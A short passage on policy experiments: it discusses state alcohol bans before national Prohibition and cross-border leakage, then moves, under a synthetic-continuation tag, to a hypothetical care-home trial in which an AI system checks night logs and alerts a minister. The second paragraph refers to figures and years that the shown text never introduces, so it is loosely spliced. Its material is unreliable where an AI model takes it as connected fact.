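Even a real experiment can mislead when people and goods cross the border. Many American states banned alcohol before 1920, and Dills and Miron find that these bans had very little effect on cirrhosis. A careful voter might have concluded that a national ban would fail too, but supporters could have replied that drinkers in dry states got their whisky from wet ones, and that only a national ban would stop them. The later fall in cirrhosis suggests that the supporters were partly right, though the national ban caused harms that no state's experience had fully revealed.

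A trial and an expiry date would have worked well together for the care homes. When the medical society confirmed the nurse's figures in year 14, the minister could have ordered a third of the homes to unlock their doors for a year, and announced that the rest would follow unless serious falls rose by more than a stated amount. An AI system could have checked the night logs every morning and alerted him if residents were getting hurt. The ban would have come in year 15 instead of year 25. A minister who needed the owners' goodwill might still have refused, but he would have had to give a reason for the delay.
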